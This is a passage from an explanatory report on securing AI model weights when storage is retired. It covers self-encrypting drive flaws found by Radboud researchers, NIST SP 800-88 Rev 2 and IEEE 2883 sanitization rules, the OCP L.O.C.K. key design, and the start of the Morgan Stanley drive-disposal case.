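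3. The drive encrypts, or "wraps," the media key with the second key. It saves the wrapped version and deletes the unwrapped one.
4. Whenever the drive starts up, the server sends the password. The drive calculates the second key again, unwraps the media key and keeps it in working memory until the power goes off.
5. To erase the drive, the owner sends a command that replaces the media key with a new random one. The old data stays on the chips, but the drive has lost the only key that could decrypt it.

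The second key lets the owner change the password without encrypting the whole drive again, because the drive only has to rewrap the same media key. In a data center, the server or a separate key server usually supplies the secret, since typing passwords into thousands of machines is impractical.

If the owner never sets a password, the drive stops after the first step and unlocks itself for anyone. If a DGX B300's cache drive fails in this state and goes back to NVIDIA, its data is no safer than on an ordinary drive. The owner can still erase a working drive quickly, whether or not it has a password.

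Overwriting 7.68 TB at 5 GB per second takes about 26 minutes and can miss the spare flash. Destroying the 32-byte key typically takes a fraction of a second, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), a draft of NIST's current guidance. It also makes every stale copy on the chips unreadable, because the drive encrypted those with the same key.

Erasure by destroying the key is hard to check because the chips hold what looks like random noise both before and after. For this reason, Wei and colleagues could not judge whether the erasure had worked on one of their drives.

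### Nine drives at Radboud University

Meijer and van Gastel, in *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), examined how nine solid-state drives protect their keys. They assumed an attacker who has the drive, switched off, but can't get the password from its owner. A repair depot or a second-hand buyer would be in the same position.

The drives came from Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk. The manufacturers behind these brands produced roughly 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. Seven were internal drives and two were portable USB drives.

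The researchers first needed each drive's firmware, which some manufacturers offer as a complete download. Otherwise they copied it from the drive through JTAG, a debugging connection on the circuit board that lets an engineer pause the processor and change its memory. Crucial had switched JTAG off in the MX300, so the researchers rewrote the startup code in a small separate flash chip. On the Sandisk X600 they also had to exploit a flaw in the controller's permanent startup code. They then studied how the firmware handled passwords and tried to unlock the drives without the passwords.

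The simplest failure was in the Crucial MX100. The drive checked the password against a stored value and unlocked if they matched, but it didn't use the password to protect the media key. Everything needed to decrypt the data was therefore on the drive. The researchers unlocked it by using JTAG to change the checking routine so that it accepted any password.

The later MX300 did wrap its keys using the password. But when Windows set up encryption on it, the drive also saved 18 copies of the wrapping key under an all-zero password. The researchers could use any of these copies to decrypt the data.

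| Drive | Main weakness | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | Password does not protect the key | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | Copies of the wrapping key under an all-zero password | Compromised |
| Sandisk X600 | Similar copy present in most configurations | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Password does not protect the key in one mode | Depends on settings |
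| Samsung 950 PRO | Same weakness, in a mode its owners are unlikely to use | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3 and T5 portable | Password does not protect the key | Compromised |

The team showed the T5's weakness by saving the drive's security data before setting a password. It later restored one 16-byte block of that data, and the drive then unlocked. The team did not build a complete attack on the T5.

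The Samsung internal drives support two password systems, ATA security and TCG Opal. ATA security was designed to control access and does not specify encryption. TCG Opal was designed for encryption, and the researchers found no weakness in how the drives derived keys under it. An operator's data could therefore be safe or exposed depending on how the drives are configured.

Meijer and van Gastel put much of the blame on the standards. Opal allows multiple passwords, each of which can unlock any combination of separately encrypted areas, but it has no published reference implementation, so each manufacturer had to design its own. The official compliance tests check only that a drive responds correctly to commands, so a drive that rejects wrong passwords can pass even if its encryption key does not depend on the password.

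### An old key in worn flash

Wear levelling caused another problem for erasure on the Samsung 840 EVO. The drive can write its key records, like other data, to a new place in the flash each time it updates them. If the owner sets a password after using the drive for a while, the drive writes a new record with the media key wrapped, but the old record, with the key unprotected, may still be on the chips.

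The researchers found that this happened about once every 20 updates. They recovered an old record and used one of Samsung's own diagnostic commands to reactivate it. They still called the attack mostly theoretical, because about a week of ordinary office use overwrote the old record. Samsung told them that its drives from the 850 EVO onward keep the record at a fixed location.

Someone may unplug a retired drive minutes after erasing it, so the drive may not get a week of normal use. If an erase command left the old key behind in the same way, the key could stay on the chips for years. The study tested this on password changes and did not show it happening after an erasure. A manufacturer can prevent it. When the Sandisk X600 removes its unprotected copy of the wrapping key, it immediately cleans up the area and erases all the earlier versions, and the researchers confirmed that none remained.

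### BitLocker and the manufacturers' fixes

The findings also affected people who thought they were using software encryption. BitLocker, the encryption program in Windows, turned off its own encryption by default if a drive reported that it supported hardware encryption. Many users were therefore relying on the drive's firmware without knowing it.

The researchers told the Dutch government's cybersecurity center and the manufacturers about most of the flaws in early 2018 and went public that November. Microsoft then published instructions for forcing BitLocker to use software encryption. In build 18317, a preview of the next Windows 10 version, it made software encryption BitLocker's default instead of the drive's own encryption.

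Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, and Samsung released it for its two portable ones, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. For the EVO drives, Samsung recommended software encryption. These fixes help only if the owner installs them before the drive breaks.

All nine drives were made for personal computers, so the results don't apply directly to data center models. Seagate, whose drives were not in the study, said its self-encrypting drives had certified protections against these threats. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published the statement. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of the NVMe drives now used in AI servers. Such a study would be valuable because people couldn't have noticed the MX100's flaw just by using the drive.

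Meijer and van Gastel recommend adding software encryption, preferably from an open-source program that outsiders have audited. Drive encryption can stay on underneath without reducing speed, so a thief would have to defeat both. Software encryption puts a key in the server's memory, where a cold-boot attack can reach it. But they point out that drive encryption usually has the same weakness, since the server keeps a secret in memory to unlock the drive after sleep mode.

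### NIST's conditions for cryptographic erase

NIST accepts cryptographic erase as a way to purge a drive, which is to make its data unrecoverable even in an advanced laboratory. The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (September 2025) removed the instructions for most other methods and expanded those for cryptographic erase. The July draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard explains the reasoning in detail.

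The draft advises against cryptographic erase if someone stored sensitive data on the drive before turning on encryption and didn't wipe the drive in between, or if nobody knows whether this happened. A self-encrypting drive avoids this problem almost automatically, although a few areas, such as the device's logs, may be unencrypted.

The key and the cipher must also be strong. A 256-bit key gives much less protection if the drive's random number generator is poor. If the generator could produce only 2<sup>40</sup> different keys (about a trillion), a computer testing a billion keys a second would try them all in 18 minutes. The final version calls for a security strength of at least 128 bits, according to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. US federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, a government standard.

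To erase the data this way, the owner has to destroy every copy of the media key. Destroying the second key, which encrypts the media key, is also enough if that encryption is as strong as the encryption of the data. The owner also needs to know where the drive stores its keys and whether its erase command covers all of those locations.

The draft lists ten things for a buyer to find out from the manufacturer, including what the drive does if it finds a defect where it stores a key. In the draft's sample answer, an imaginary "Acme" drive tries to rewrite the faulty location, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. The example is slightly worrying because the faulty location might still contain a readable key. An operator with highly valuable weights should probably ask for a drive that reports the defect.

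When keys are stored outside the drive, the draft warns that a backup copy, or one held by a third party, could someday be used to decrypt the data. It permits cryptographic erase only if the organization is confident that it protected those copies adequately and has destroyed them all. NIST says the final version clarifies when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable," which leaves the decision to the organization.

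### Weights encrypted by a key-management system

Large operators often keep their keys in a key-management system, a separate service that creates keys and gives them to authorized machines. In a common arrangement, the system generates a data key for a weight file, and the storage software uses that key to encrypt the file before writing anything to a drive. The system also encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that never leaves the system, and the wrapped key is stored next to the file. When a server loads the model, it has the system unwrap the data key.

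If the operator encrypts the weights before writing them to a drive and keeps the master key elsewhere, a drive that leaves the building carries only encrypted weights and a key that is itself encrypted with the master key. This protects the weights even if the drive is stolen or stops responding, and it doesn't depend on the drive's own firmware. The operator can later make the weights unreadable on every drive at once, including lost ones, by destroying the master key.

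A company normally discards drives while the model is still in use, which makes it harder to erase them by destroying the key. Suppose 1,000 drives hold parts of a model encrypted with the same data key, and one of them fails. Destroying the key would make the other 999 unreadable, so the operator keeps it. The failed drive is then encrypted but not erased, and anyone who has it can wait for the key to leak in a later break-in.

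One solution is to add a second layer of encryption with a different key for each drive. When a drive leaves, the operator destroys only that drive's key. A thousand keys take up just 32 KB, but the operator has to keep track of which key belongs to which drive.

| Question | Drive's own key | Key-management system, one key per model | Key-management system, one key per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was everything encrypted from the start? | Almost always | Only if no one saved an unencrypted copy | Yes, if it covers the whole drive |
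| Can the operator destroy the key while the model is in use? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does erasure work on a dead drive? | No | Yes, once the model is retired | Yes |
| Where could other copies of the key be? | Elsewhere in the drive's flash | Backups, replicas, server memory | Backups, replicas, server memory |

The storage system may encrypt the weight file, but a server has to decrypt it to run the model and might then save the decrypted version on its local cache drives. A researcher might also leave a temporary decrypted copy on a boot drive. These drives need their own encryption, because destroying the storage system's key would leave the copies on them readable.

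The last row takes the most work. A key-management system has backups so that a failure doesn't destroy the owner's data, but those backups also preserve keys the owner wants to destroy. A server may also keep a key in memory until it restarts. To meet NIST's conditions, an operator has to cover all these copies in its procedure and record when the last one was erased.

Some drives can take their keys directly from an outside system. SNIA explains that with a feature called Key Per I/O, each write command can specify a different key, and the drive keeps none of the keys after it loses power. One drive could then hold several models under separate keys. If the feature works as intended, a failed drive in a shipping box would contain no media keys.

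### The L.O.C.K. design

Cloud companies usually destroy their old drives because they do not trust cryptographic erase. OCP (2025), the specification for a design called L.O.C.K. ("Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management"), cites the Radboud study as a reason for this distrust. OCP is the Open Compute Project, in which data center companies share hardware designs.

Huffman and Prewitt (2024), from Google and Microsoft, introduced the project at an industry conference. They said that drive encryption varies in quality, is tedious to audit and is "herculean" to fix after installation. They proposed an open design that every manufacturer could use and anyone could inspect, similar to the reference implementation that Opal lacked.

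In an ordinary self-encrypting drive, the main firmware handles the media key. L.O.C.K. moves this job to a separate security block on the drive's controller chip. The firmware can instruct the block to load a key into the encryption circuit but has no access to the key itself, so a bug in the firmware, or even malicious firmware, should not reveal it. The block is based on Caliptra, an open-source design for security hardware in data center chips.

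L.O.C.K. also changes what an attacker would need to reconstruct the media key. The security block combines several secrets with a one-way key derivation function, or KDF:

epoch key = KDF(soft key, hard key)

media key secret = KDF(epoch key, owner's key, any outside keys)

The drive uses the media key secret either to decrypt the media key or to generate it. If any input is missing, the drive can't recover the media key.

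The soft key is in flash. The hard key comes from a random seed that the drive stores in fuses, tiny components on the chip that it can change permanently. Destroying either key erases the whole drive, but fuses also avoid the 840 EVO's problem, that flash may move a record and leave the old version behind, because the seed stays in one place. The security block can then report that the keys are gone, which gives the operator some evidence besides the firmware's own report.

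The outside keys are optional. Each comes from another party that has to approve access, such as a remote key server, and the drive never stores the access key that this party sends. The access key is encrypted in transit, so the server in between can't read it. Even if a whole server were returned for repair with its drives and security chip, the recipient couldn't read the weights without the remote party's help. The operator could also make the data on a dead drive unreadable by destroying its access key, although this again depends on finding every copy.

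OCP designed L.O.C.K. to withstand attackers up to the level of a state. The specification assumes that they may steal a drive, take it apart, run their own firmware on it, and have all the design documents and even the manufacturer's signing keys. The drive's ordinary firmware still handles some jobs, such as matching the right key to each area of the drive. Because a manufacturer could integrate L.O.C.K. incorrectly, manufacturers are expected to submit their products to an outside security review.

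Engineers from Google, Microsoft, Samsung, Solidigm, Kioxia and Micron contributed to the specification, which describes L.O.C.K. as a commitment for Google's and Microsoft's storage products. Microsoft says Caliptra 2.1 implements the design.

Version 1.0 of the specification is dated September 2025. The project may not have been quite finished then, because the program entry for an October talk, *OCP L.O.C.K* (Open Source Firmware Conference, 2025), still listed an update on "progress towards a 1.0 release." *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025), a set of slides for manufacturers, also referred to a release candidate. The online specification now lists further changes that have no release date, including new rules for the seed in the fuses.

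As of 2026, L.O.C.K. is a published design that large customers support, but none of these sources mentions a drive on sale that uses it. Most drives that data centers are retiring now are older than the specification, so operators will have to rely on manufacturers' own designs for several more years.

### If someone breaks the cipher later

Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted weights on the drive's chips. Someone could buy the drive today, keep it, and read the weights years later if the cipher is broken by then. This costs almost nothing, and an intelligence service could do it with thousands of drives. The original owner couldn't re-encrypt the weights with a stronger cipher because it would no longer have the drives.

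Weights also lose much of their commercial value when better models appear, so a thief who has to wait 20 years to read them may find they are worth little. But old weights could still reveal private training data or the developer's methods, and a model that was dangerous when new might still be dangerous.

Future quantum computers would help an attacker much less against AES-256 than against the public-key methods that protect internet connections. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, searches *N* possible keys in roughly √*N* steps, so searching the 2<sup>256</sup> keys of AES-256 would take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A quantum computer doing a billion steps a second, far beyond anything in existence, would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Splitting the search among several machines speeds it up only by the square root of their number, so a million of them would still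 take about 10<sup>19</sup> years.

AES-128 has a smaller safety margin. At the same imaginary speed, one machine would need 2<sup>64</sup> steps, or about 585 years, and a million machines could finish in seven months. The Opal standard allows either AES-128 or AES-256, so an operator worried about the distant future should check that its drives use AES-256.

Most drives apply the cipher in a mode called XTS. According to Suhler (2024), an engineer at the drive maker Kioxia, NIST pointed out a problem with XTS that will weaken its security as drives develop, and the IEEE began revising its standard. The L.O.C.K. specification cites a limit in the revised standard of 2<sup>44</sup> blocks of 16 bytes for each key. That is about 281 TB, or 37 times the capacity of a 7.68 TB drive. Under L.O.C.K., the drive's firmware is responsible for enforcing this limit.

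Some encryption methods have failed suddenly after years of study. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to withstand quantum computers. SIKE was based on a scheme from 2011, and NIST was still considering it as a future standard. The attack recovered a key from the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. It did not affect the algorithms that NIST had selected in July 2022.

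SIKE was a public-key method that worked quite differently from AES, so its failure is no evidence that AES or drive encryption is weak. But it does make the general objection harder to dismiss. A company can replace a weak algorithm on its own servers within months, but it can't change the encryption on a drive it sold last year.

Chandramouli and Hibbard write that cryptographic erase can supplement other methods. On a working drive, the operator can easily do both, first destroying the key, which protects the drive within a second, and then running a block erase to remove the encrypted data. A later failure of the cipher would then expose data only if the block erase had also failed.

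A drive that no longer responds can't carry out either command. If its key is stored in an outside system, the operator can still destroy the key, but the encrypted weights remain on the drive's chips. An operator that wants to protect the weights for decades has to keep the drive and physically destroy it.

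## NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2 and IEEE 2883: the rules for wiping media

Operators usually consult two documents to decide whether wiping a drive or destroying its encryption key is enough for the data in question. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) covers how to choose a method, check the result and keep records. IEEE 2883, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the techniques for each kind of drive. Neither covers GPUs, memory modules or management chips in much detail, so an operator retiring an AI server has to work out some of the rules itself.

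### Clear, purge and destroy

Both documents divide sanitization into three levels, according to how hard someone might try to recover the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard define the levels in the July 2025 draft of the NIST guide:

- Clear removes data from all the storage that a user can address. It protects against simple attempts at recovery through the device's normal connection, for instance with recovery software.
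- Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but leaves the device potentially reusable.
- Destroy makes recovery just as infeasible, and nobody can store data on the device afterwards. IEEE 2883 calls this level "destruct."

A footnote in the draft gives a nation state as an example of a party with such a laboratory. Purge and destroy are therefore meant to defeat the same attacker, but differ in whether the device survives. According to *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2023), purged data must stay unrecoverable even if someone takes the device apart and reads the storage medium directly.

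A cleared drive can still contain everything it held before. SNIA lists "deallocate," the NVMe counterpart of TRIM, as a clearing technique. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, a factory reset that deletes only the pointers to files also counts as clearing, as long as the device's user interface doesn't help anyone recover the data. Clearing would stop someone who happened to buy the drive and had only free software, but not someone with the $1,000 circuit board from the San Diego experiments.

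Destruction must also prevent data recovery in a laboratory. Bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read, so a drive can be unusable without meeting the guide's definition of destroyed.

### From the 2006 guide to Revision 2

NIST published the first version of SP 800-88 in September 2006. Kissel, Scholl and colleagues (2006) described sanitization as removing data with "reasonable assurance" that nobody can easily retrieve it. Revision 1 followed in December 2014, with tables of instructions for individual types of device. According to NIST's online glossary, Revision 1 already defined purge as making data infeasible to recover with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, so that definition has barely changed since.

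By 2022, the wiping instructions in Revision 1's tables had not kept pace with new drive interfaces and firmware, and some of the people who had maintained the guide had retired or died, according to Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a vendor's blog post. NIST released a draft of Revision 2 on July 21, 2025, took comments until August 29 and published the final version on September 26. Some organizations still use the old instructions. For example, UTHSC's *Data and Media Sanitization*, a university's guidance for its staff, is based on the Revision 1 tables.

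Revision 2 has no such tables. NIST's announcement describes it as a guide to running a sanitization program, which means setting a policy, assigning responsibilities, deciding how to treat each kind of data and keeping records. For all techniques except cryptographic erase, NIST refers organizations to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency (NSA) specifications or a standard the organization has approved.

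The third choice lets an AI developer write sensible rules for GPUs, which NIST does not provide, but it also lets a careless company approve whatever it already does.

Revision 2 also discourages overwriting media in multiple passes. The military methods that performed so unevenly on flash in San Diego required several passes, and Chandramouli and Hibbard mention procedures with as many as 39. They recommend purge or destroy instead because the extra passes add very little protection. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure software company Blancco, reports that the final version recommends purge over clear whenever possible. That version also no longer accepts degaussing as a way to destroy a device, although the July draft still called it a potential destruction technique.

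### What IEEE 2883 specifies

IEEE (2022) released the 67-page IEEE 2883 standard on August 17. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, explains that some earlier standards contained no mandatory requirements, so claims of compliance with them were meaningless. IEEE 2883 has conformance requirements, and Hatfield (2022), in *IEEE 2883 Standard*, notes that it specifies techniques for each storage medium and interface.

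Jetico's *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021), which the wiping-software company updated in September 2026, lists the main ones:

| Drive | Clear | Purge |
|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | One overwrite | Overwrite with the drive's sanitize command, cryptographic erase or degaussing |
| Solid-state drive with a SATA or SAS connection | Overwrite | Block erase or cryptographic erase |
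| NVMe drive | Format command or overwrite | Sanitize command, with block erase or cryptographic erase |

Overwriting a hard disk appears at both levels because there are two ways to do it. The server's ordinary write commands reach only the addresses the disk exposes, so they miss bad sectors that the disk has replaced with spares, which may still hold data. The sanitize command makes the disk do the overwriting itself, so it can reach those sectors too.

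On NVMe drives, the level of sanitization can depend on which command the operator runs. Format with the user data erase option clears the drive, whereas Sanitize purges it. Suhler adds that sanitization covers the entire device, including its caches and its controller memory buffer, which is memory on the drive that the server can use directly. Fragments of a weight file could be in the caches or the buffer.

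*Storage Sanitization Why When How* (Suhler, 2023) describes a procedure in which a technician takes the drive out of use, sends the sanitize command, confirms that it succeeded and tries again if it did not. The technician then reads some or all of the drive to check that a known pattern is gone, and records the result. If the command or the check fails, the owner may destroy the drive. BitRaser reproduces a flowchart from the standard with a similar series of retries, in which purge follows a failed clear and destruct follows a failed purge.

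IEEE 2883 accepts three ways to destroy a device: disintegrating, incinerating and melting it. It no longer accepts shredding or pulverizing, which are probably what most people picture when they hear that a company destroys its drives. NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2 still lists both but recommends them only for the least sensitive data. Storage materials have become harder, and storage has become so dense that a small fragment of a modern chip can hold a lot of data.

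### Choosing a method, and storage in the cloud

IEEE (2025) published a companion, IEEE 2883.1, on June 19. It gives recommendations for choosing among the methods before an organization reuses, sells or disposes of storage. According to BitRaser, it treats the choice partly as a matter of governance because organizations face different risks and regulations. Readers still need the main standard to learn what each method does to the data.

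A second companion, P2883.2, will cover virtualized and cloud storage. The "P" marks an unfinished project, and Returna still describes P2883.2 as in development. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) lists it alongside P3406, a framework for purge and destruct.

The gap matters to any AI developer that keeps its weights in rented storage. The developer can delete a file, but it can't access the physical drives and usually doesn't know which ones held the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that cryptographic erase may be the only workable option in that situation, and that customers should understand their options before they store anything sensitive. A developer should therefore encrypt its weights under keys it controls before uploading them.

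The cloud provider has a related problem when one customer leaves and the drive still holds other customers' data. A dedicated erase command usually works on the whole drive, so the provider can't use it, and ordinary overwriting may miss copies that the drive has moved elsewhere. If the drive encrypts each customer's area under a separate key, the provider can destroy only the departing customer's key. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept this kind of partial sanitization as better than none, partly because the drive stays in the provider's building and customers can reach it only through commands. That reasoning no longer holds once a failed drive goes back to its manufacturer.

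### Verification and validation

Revision 2 separates verification from validation. Verification means inspecting the outcome to see whether the technique ran successfully, and validation means deciding whether it was effective enough for the data in question. If a technician degausses a solid-state drive and the machine works properly, the operation passes verification but fails validation, because the data is still on the chips.

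In the draft, validation is mostly a review of evidence rather than proof that the data is gone. The reviewer checks reported errors, the drive's health, and whether the method suited the medium, qualified people did the work and the erasure covered the spare flash. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that sampling the drive's contents after clear or purge is unnecessary unless the organization requires it.

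The San Diego team's Drive B reported a successful erase but had erased nothing. It would probably still pass both checks, because the built-in erase command was a suitable technique for it.

IEEE 2883 is stricter. According to Jetico's *IEEE 2883-2022 Standard for Sanitizing Storage Explained*, an organization should read randomly chosen locations that make up at least 5% of the addressable space after clearing a drive, and the entire space after purging one. A cryptographic erase may be impossible to verify this way, as the previous section explained.

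At 5 GB per second, reading 5% of a 7.68 TB drive takes a little over a minute, and reading all of it takes about 26 minutes. The 5% sample is enough to catch a drive that has erased nothing, but it is poor at finding a few leftover fragments. If ten small fragments survive in random places, it misses all of them about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). With 100 fragments, that chance falls below 1%. Neither test reads the spare flash. For drives that have held valuable weights, the full reading is worth 26 minutes of unattended machine time, and an operator can require it even though NIST does not.

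*Storage Sanitization* (Hibbard, 2022) describes the purpose of verification as determining the residual risk, which is a more modest and realistic aim than certainty.

### Trusting the manufacturer's command

All logical purge techniques rely on the drive's firmware to do what the manufacturer promises. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that users may find it difficult or impossible to know how a drive carries out an erase command. They caution that a command's name can imply more than the command does, and that the same command can work quite differently on two interfaces.

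They suggest asking the vendor before buying which sanitize commands the device supports, which areas each command misses, how long it takes, whether anyone has tested it, and whether the device complies with IEEE 2883. These are good questions, and a large customer can make the answers a condition of purchase. But the vendor's answers will mainly cover limitations that the manufacturer already knows about. The maker of Drive B would presumably have answered in good faith that its erase command worked.

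Independent testing would help more. Suhler reported in 2024 that the IEEE working group was exploring a certification program for sanitization. Connolly notes that ADISA, a certification body, has already certified Blancco's erasure software for both Revision 2 and IEEE 2883. That certification covers the software that sends the erase command, but not the drive firmware that carries it out.

### Who has to follow the rules

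The NIST guide applies to US federal agencies under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. A related catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires agencies to sanitize or destroy digital media before disposing of it or releasing it for outside use. National security systems, such as those that hold classified information, have their own rules. For everyone else, the guide is voluntary.

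In practice, many private companies have less choice about following NIST SP 800-88, because regulators and customers refer to it. All Green Recycling's *NIST SP 800-88 Rev. 2* lists US health privacy law, the payment card industry's security standard and the Pentagon's certification program for contractors among the rules that cite the guide. The company sells data destruction, so it has a reason to make the list long. These rules are meant to protect patient, cardholder and government information. An AI developer that handles none of this information could discard a drive full of its own weights without breaking these rules, though it might break a contract with an investor or a cloud provider.

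One passage in the July draft, read literally, would even exempt such a drive from sanitization. It exempts unclassified media that has never been in a classified system and contains no personal information or information marked for official use only. A private company's weights usually fit that description. But Chandramouli and Hibbard write elsewhere that an organization should consider skipping sanitization only if disclosure would cause no damage or financial loss, which rules out skipping it for valuable weights. A company that adapts the guide should leave the exemption out.

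### A British standard that covers repair

Disposal policies often start when equipment reaches the end of its life, so they miss parts that leave earlier for repair. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2025) lists repair in its statement of purpose, alongside repurposing, disposal and destruction. It binds the department's suppliers as well as its own staff.

Before deciding what to do with a device, staff must consider whether it can be repaired, whether the vendor will exchange it and whether it shows signs of tampering. The device must stay in a controlled environment, with a recorded chain of custody, until it is sanitized. The official responsible for the risk must approve its release. If staff can't sanitize a device, they must send it to be destroyed.

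For a drive that no longer responds, this leaves no room for an ordinary warranty return.

DWP is also stricter than NIST about checking. Staff must read back the entire memory space after sanitization, look for remapped and bad sectors, and leave the device without power for at least 15 minutes. This version, which DWP published three months before Revision 2, still refers to Revision 1 in places.

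The standard is less consistent about network equipment. DWP warns that clearing "almost certainly leaves data susceptible to data recovery", so it allows clearing only for devices that stay inside the department. Yet its minimum technique for a router or switch is a factory reset, which usually does no more than clear the device. Staff who followed only the instructions for switches could release one with its old configuration still in its flash memory.

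### One retired AI server, part by part

Suppose an AI company retires an eight-GPU server that ran its best model, together with the switch it was connected to. One of the server's drives is dead. The company wants to sell whatever it safely can. The table gives a reasonable decision for each part.

| Part | Before it leaves | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy drive | Destroy the key, run a block erase and read the drive back; then destroy it if the weights are highly sensitive | Purge or destroy |
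| Dead drive | Keep it and destroy it | Destroy |
| DRAM modules | Check for persistent modules, cut the power and wait at least 15 minutes | Probably purge |
| GPUs | Cut the power and store them for a day | Probably purge |
| BMC | Change every credential, then reset it or destroy its module | Clear or destroy |
| Switch | Change every credential, remove any storage and reset it | Clear |

The standards cover working drives best, but following their advice may cost the company money. Connolly reports that the final version of Revision 2 advises purging media that stays inside the organization and allows purging for low- and moderate-sensitivity media that leaves. For highly sensitive media that leaves, it advises destruction. Connolly has no obvious reason to exaggerate this, since Blancco makes money when companies wipe drives instead of destroying them.

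The high rating still applies even though the drive held only an eighth of the model, in fragments. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend assuming that media is as sensitive as the system it came from, and they make no exception for striped files. The company could reasonably lower the rating once the model is obsolete, since they list how long data will stay sensitive as a factor. Or it could purge the drive and use it in another of its own servers. If it relies on cryptographic erase, it also has to meet the conditions described earlier, and Connolly notes that the final version cautions against relying on the technique for data that will stay sensitive for a very long time.

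The dead drive must be destroyed, because destruction is the only option when neither clear nor purge works, according to BitRaser's summary of the final version. The July draft also explains why an ordinary repair return is risky. Equipment sent out for maintenance still counts as under the owner's control if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of the data, as does equipment that a technician repairs on site under supervision. A part exchanged under warranty doesn't count, since it will never come back, and NVIDIA's standard terms treat the failed drive as this kind of exchange.

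Memory modules get much less attention. The July draft counts RAM as storage media, and so does the final version, according to BitRaser's summary, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise most organizations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power. The draft has no procedure for memory and no waiting time. Revision 1's instruction was to remove the power, according to BitRaser's *What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?*, but that instruction disappeared with the rest of the device tables. Jetico's table of IEEE 2883 techniques has rows for drives, optical discs and tape but none for memory modules.

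DWP's 15 minutes without power is a sensible substitute. Ordinary modules in the 3mdeb tests took about two minutes at most to lose their data, so 15 minutes leaves a wide margin at room temperature. Whether this counts as a purge depends on how the definition is read, because the charge has gone but nobody has ruled out the slow imprint described earlier. The rules for drives should apply to persistent modules.

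The draft does not mention GPUs. If the company treated each GPU as a highly sensitive storage device, it would have to destroy eight expensive processors to protect data that had almost certainly faded before anyone removed them. The company would do better to write a rule for GPUs into its own approved standard. Without a published retention time for HBM, the rule should require a generous time without power, such as a day on a shelf, which costs almost nothing. NVIDIA's letter of volatility should cover the other memory on the board, but Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that vendors state volatility differently, as the Dell and Supermicro lists do.

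With a dead GPU, nobody can verify anything by reading the memory back. The only evidence is a record of when it lost power.

The company usually can't purge the BMC's flash, because there may be no command that reaches every cell. Revision 1 suggested resetting embedded flash or destroying the chip. A reset is probably acceptable if the company has first changed every password and key the BMC ever held, since the old ones would then be useless to a buyer who recovered them. On machines such as the DGX B300, where the BMC is on a replaceable module, destroying the module is better.

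The switch also needs to be reset, which is easy to forget because people rarely think of a switch as storing data. Staff should check it for removable storage, which DWP requires them to take out and sanitize separately.

Each sanitized device should then get a certificate. The details Chandramouli and Hibbard list for it include the manufacturer, model, serial number, method, technique, tool and the person who checked the result. If memory modules count as storage media, a DGX B200 would need 32 certificates for its memory alone, so most operators will want to record the details automatically.

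Certificates of sanitization show only that certain devices were wiped, as Chandramouli and Hibbard point out, so they don't reveal a drive that disappeared on the way to the wiping station. To detect missing drives, the company has to record each device when it arrives, when it leaves the rack and when it reaches the wiping station, and then compare the lists.

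## Morgan Stanley and Kanagawa Prefecture: how retired drives escaped through contractors

Morgan Stanley, an American bank, and Kanagawa Prefecture, a regional government near Tokyo, both gave up old drives expecting someone else to erase them. Some drives from each ended up on online auction sites with data still on them. These drives held customer records and government documents rather than model weights, but a weight file would be just as readable if a contractor failed to wipe the drive.

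### The mover that promised to wipe drives

The most detailed account of the Morgan Stanley case is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The bank settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

In 2014 Morgan Stanley's wealth management business hired a moving and storage company to clear out its two main data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The mover had no experience in destroying data. The bank's 2013 risk assessment listed the mover's services as including "local trucking, storage and long distance moving."

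The mover had bid for the job together with an electronics recycler, which was supposed to wipe or degauss the drives and then resell the equipment. The bank would get 60 to 70% of the money. But the bank formally approved only the mover and never vetted the recycler.

The 2016 clearance involved about 4,900 devices. Many stored no data, but 53 were storage arrays, which held about 1,000 hard drives in total. The mover also took about 8,000 backup tapes from one of the sites.

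At first the recycler entered each device in a database that the bank could view, wiped the devices it resold, and issued certificates of destruction for the rest. A certificate of destruction is a contractor's statement that it has destroyed certain devices. Nobody at Morgan Stanley monitored the database or contacted the recycler, and the bank apparently never asked for its share of the resale money.

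Early in the project, the mover stopped using the recycler and started selling drives to a second company without telling the bank. The second company could wipe drives, but the mover didn't ask it to, and the company understood that the drives were already clean. It gave the mover "certificates of indemnification," in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the drives and accepted the risk of loss. The mover emailed these to the bank and called them certificates of destruction.

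The documents carried the second company's name and logo. According to the SEC, anyone at the bank who read them would have seen that an unapproved company had the drives and that nobody was wiping the drives. Nobody read the documents, and the bank kept paying the mover for wiping.

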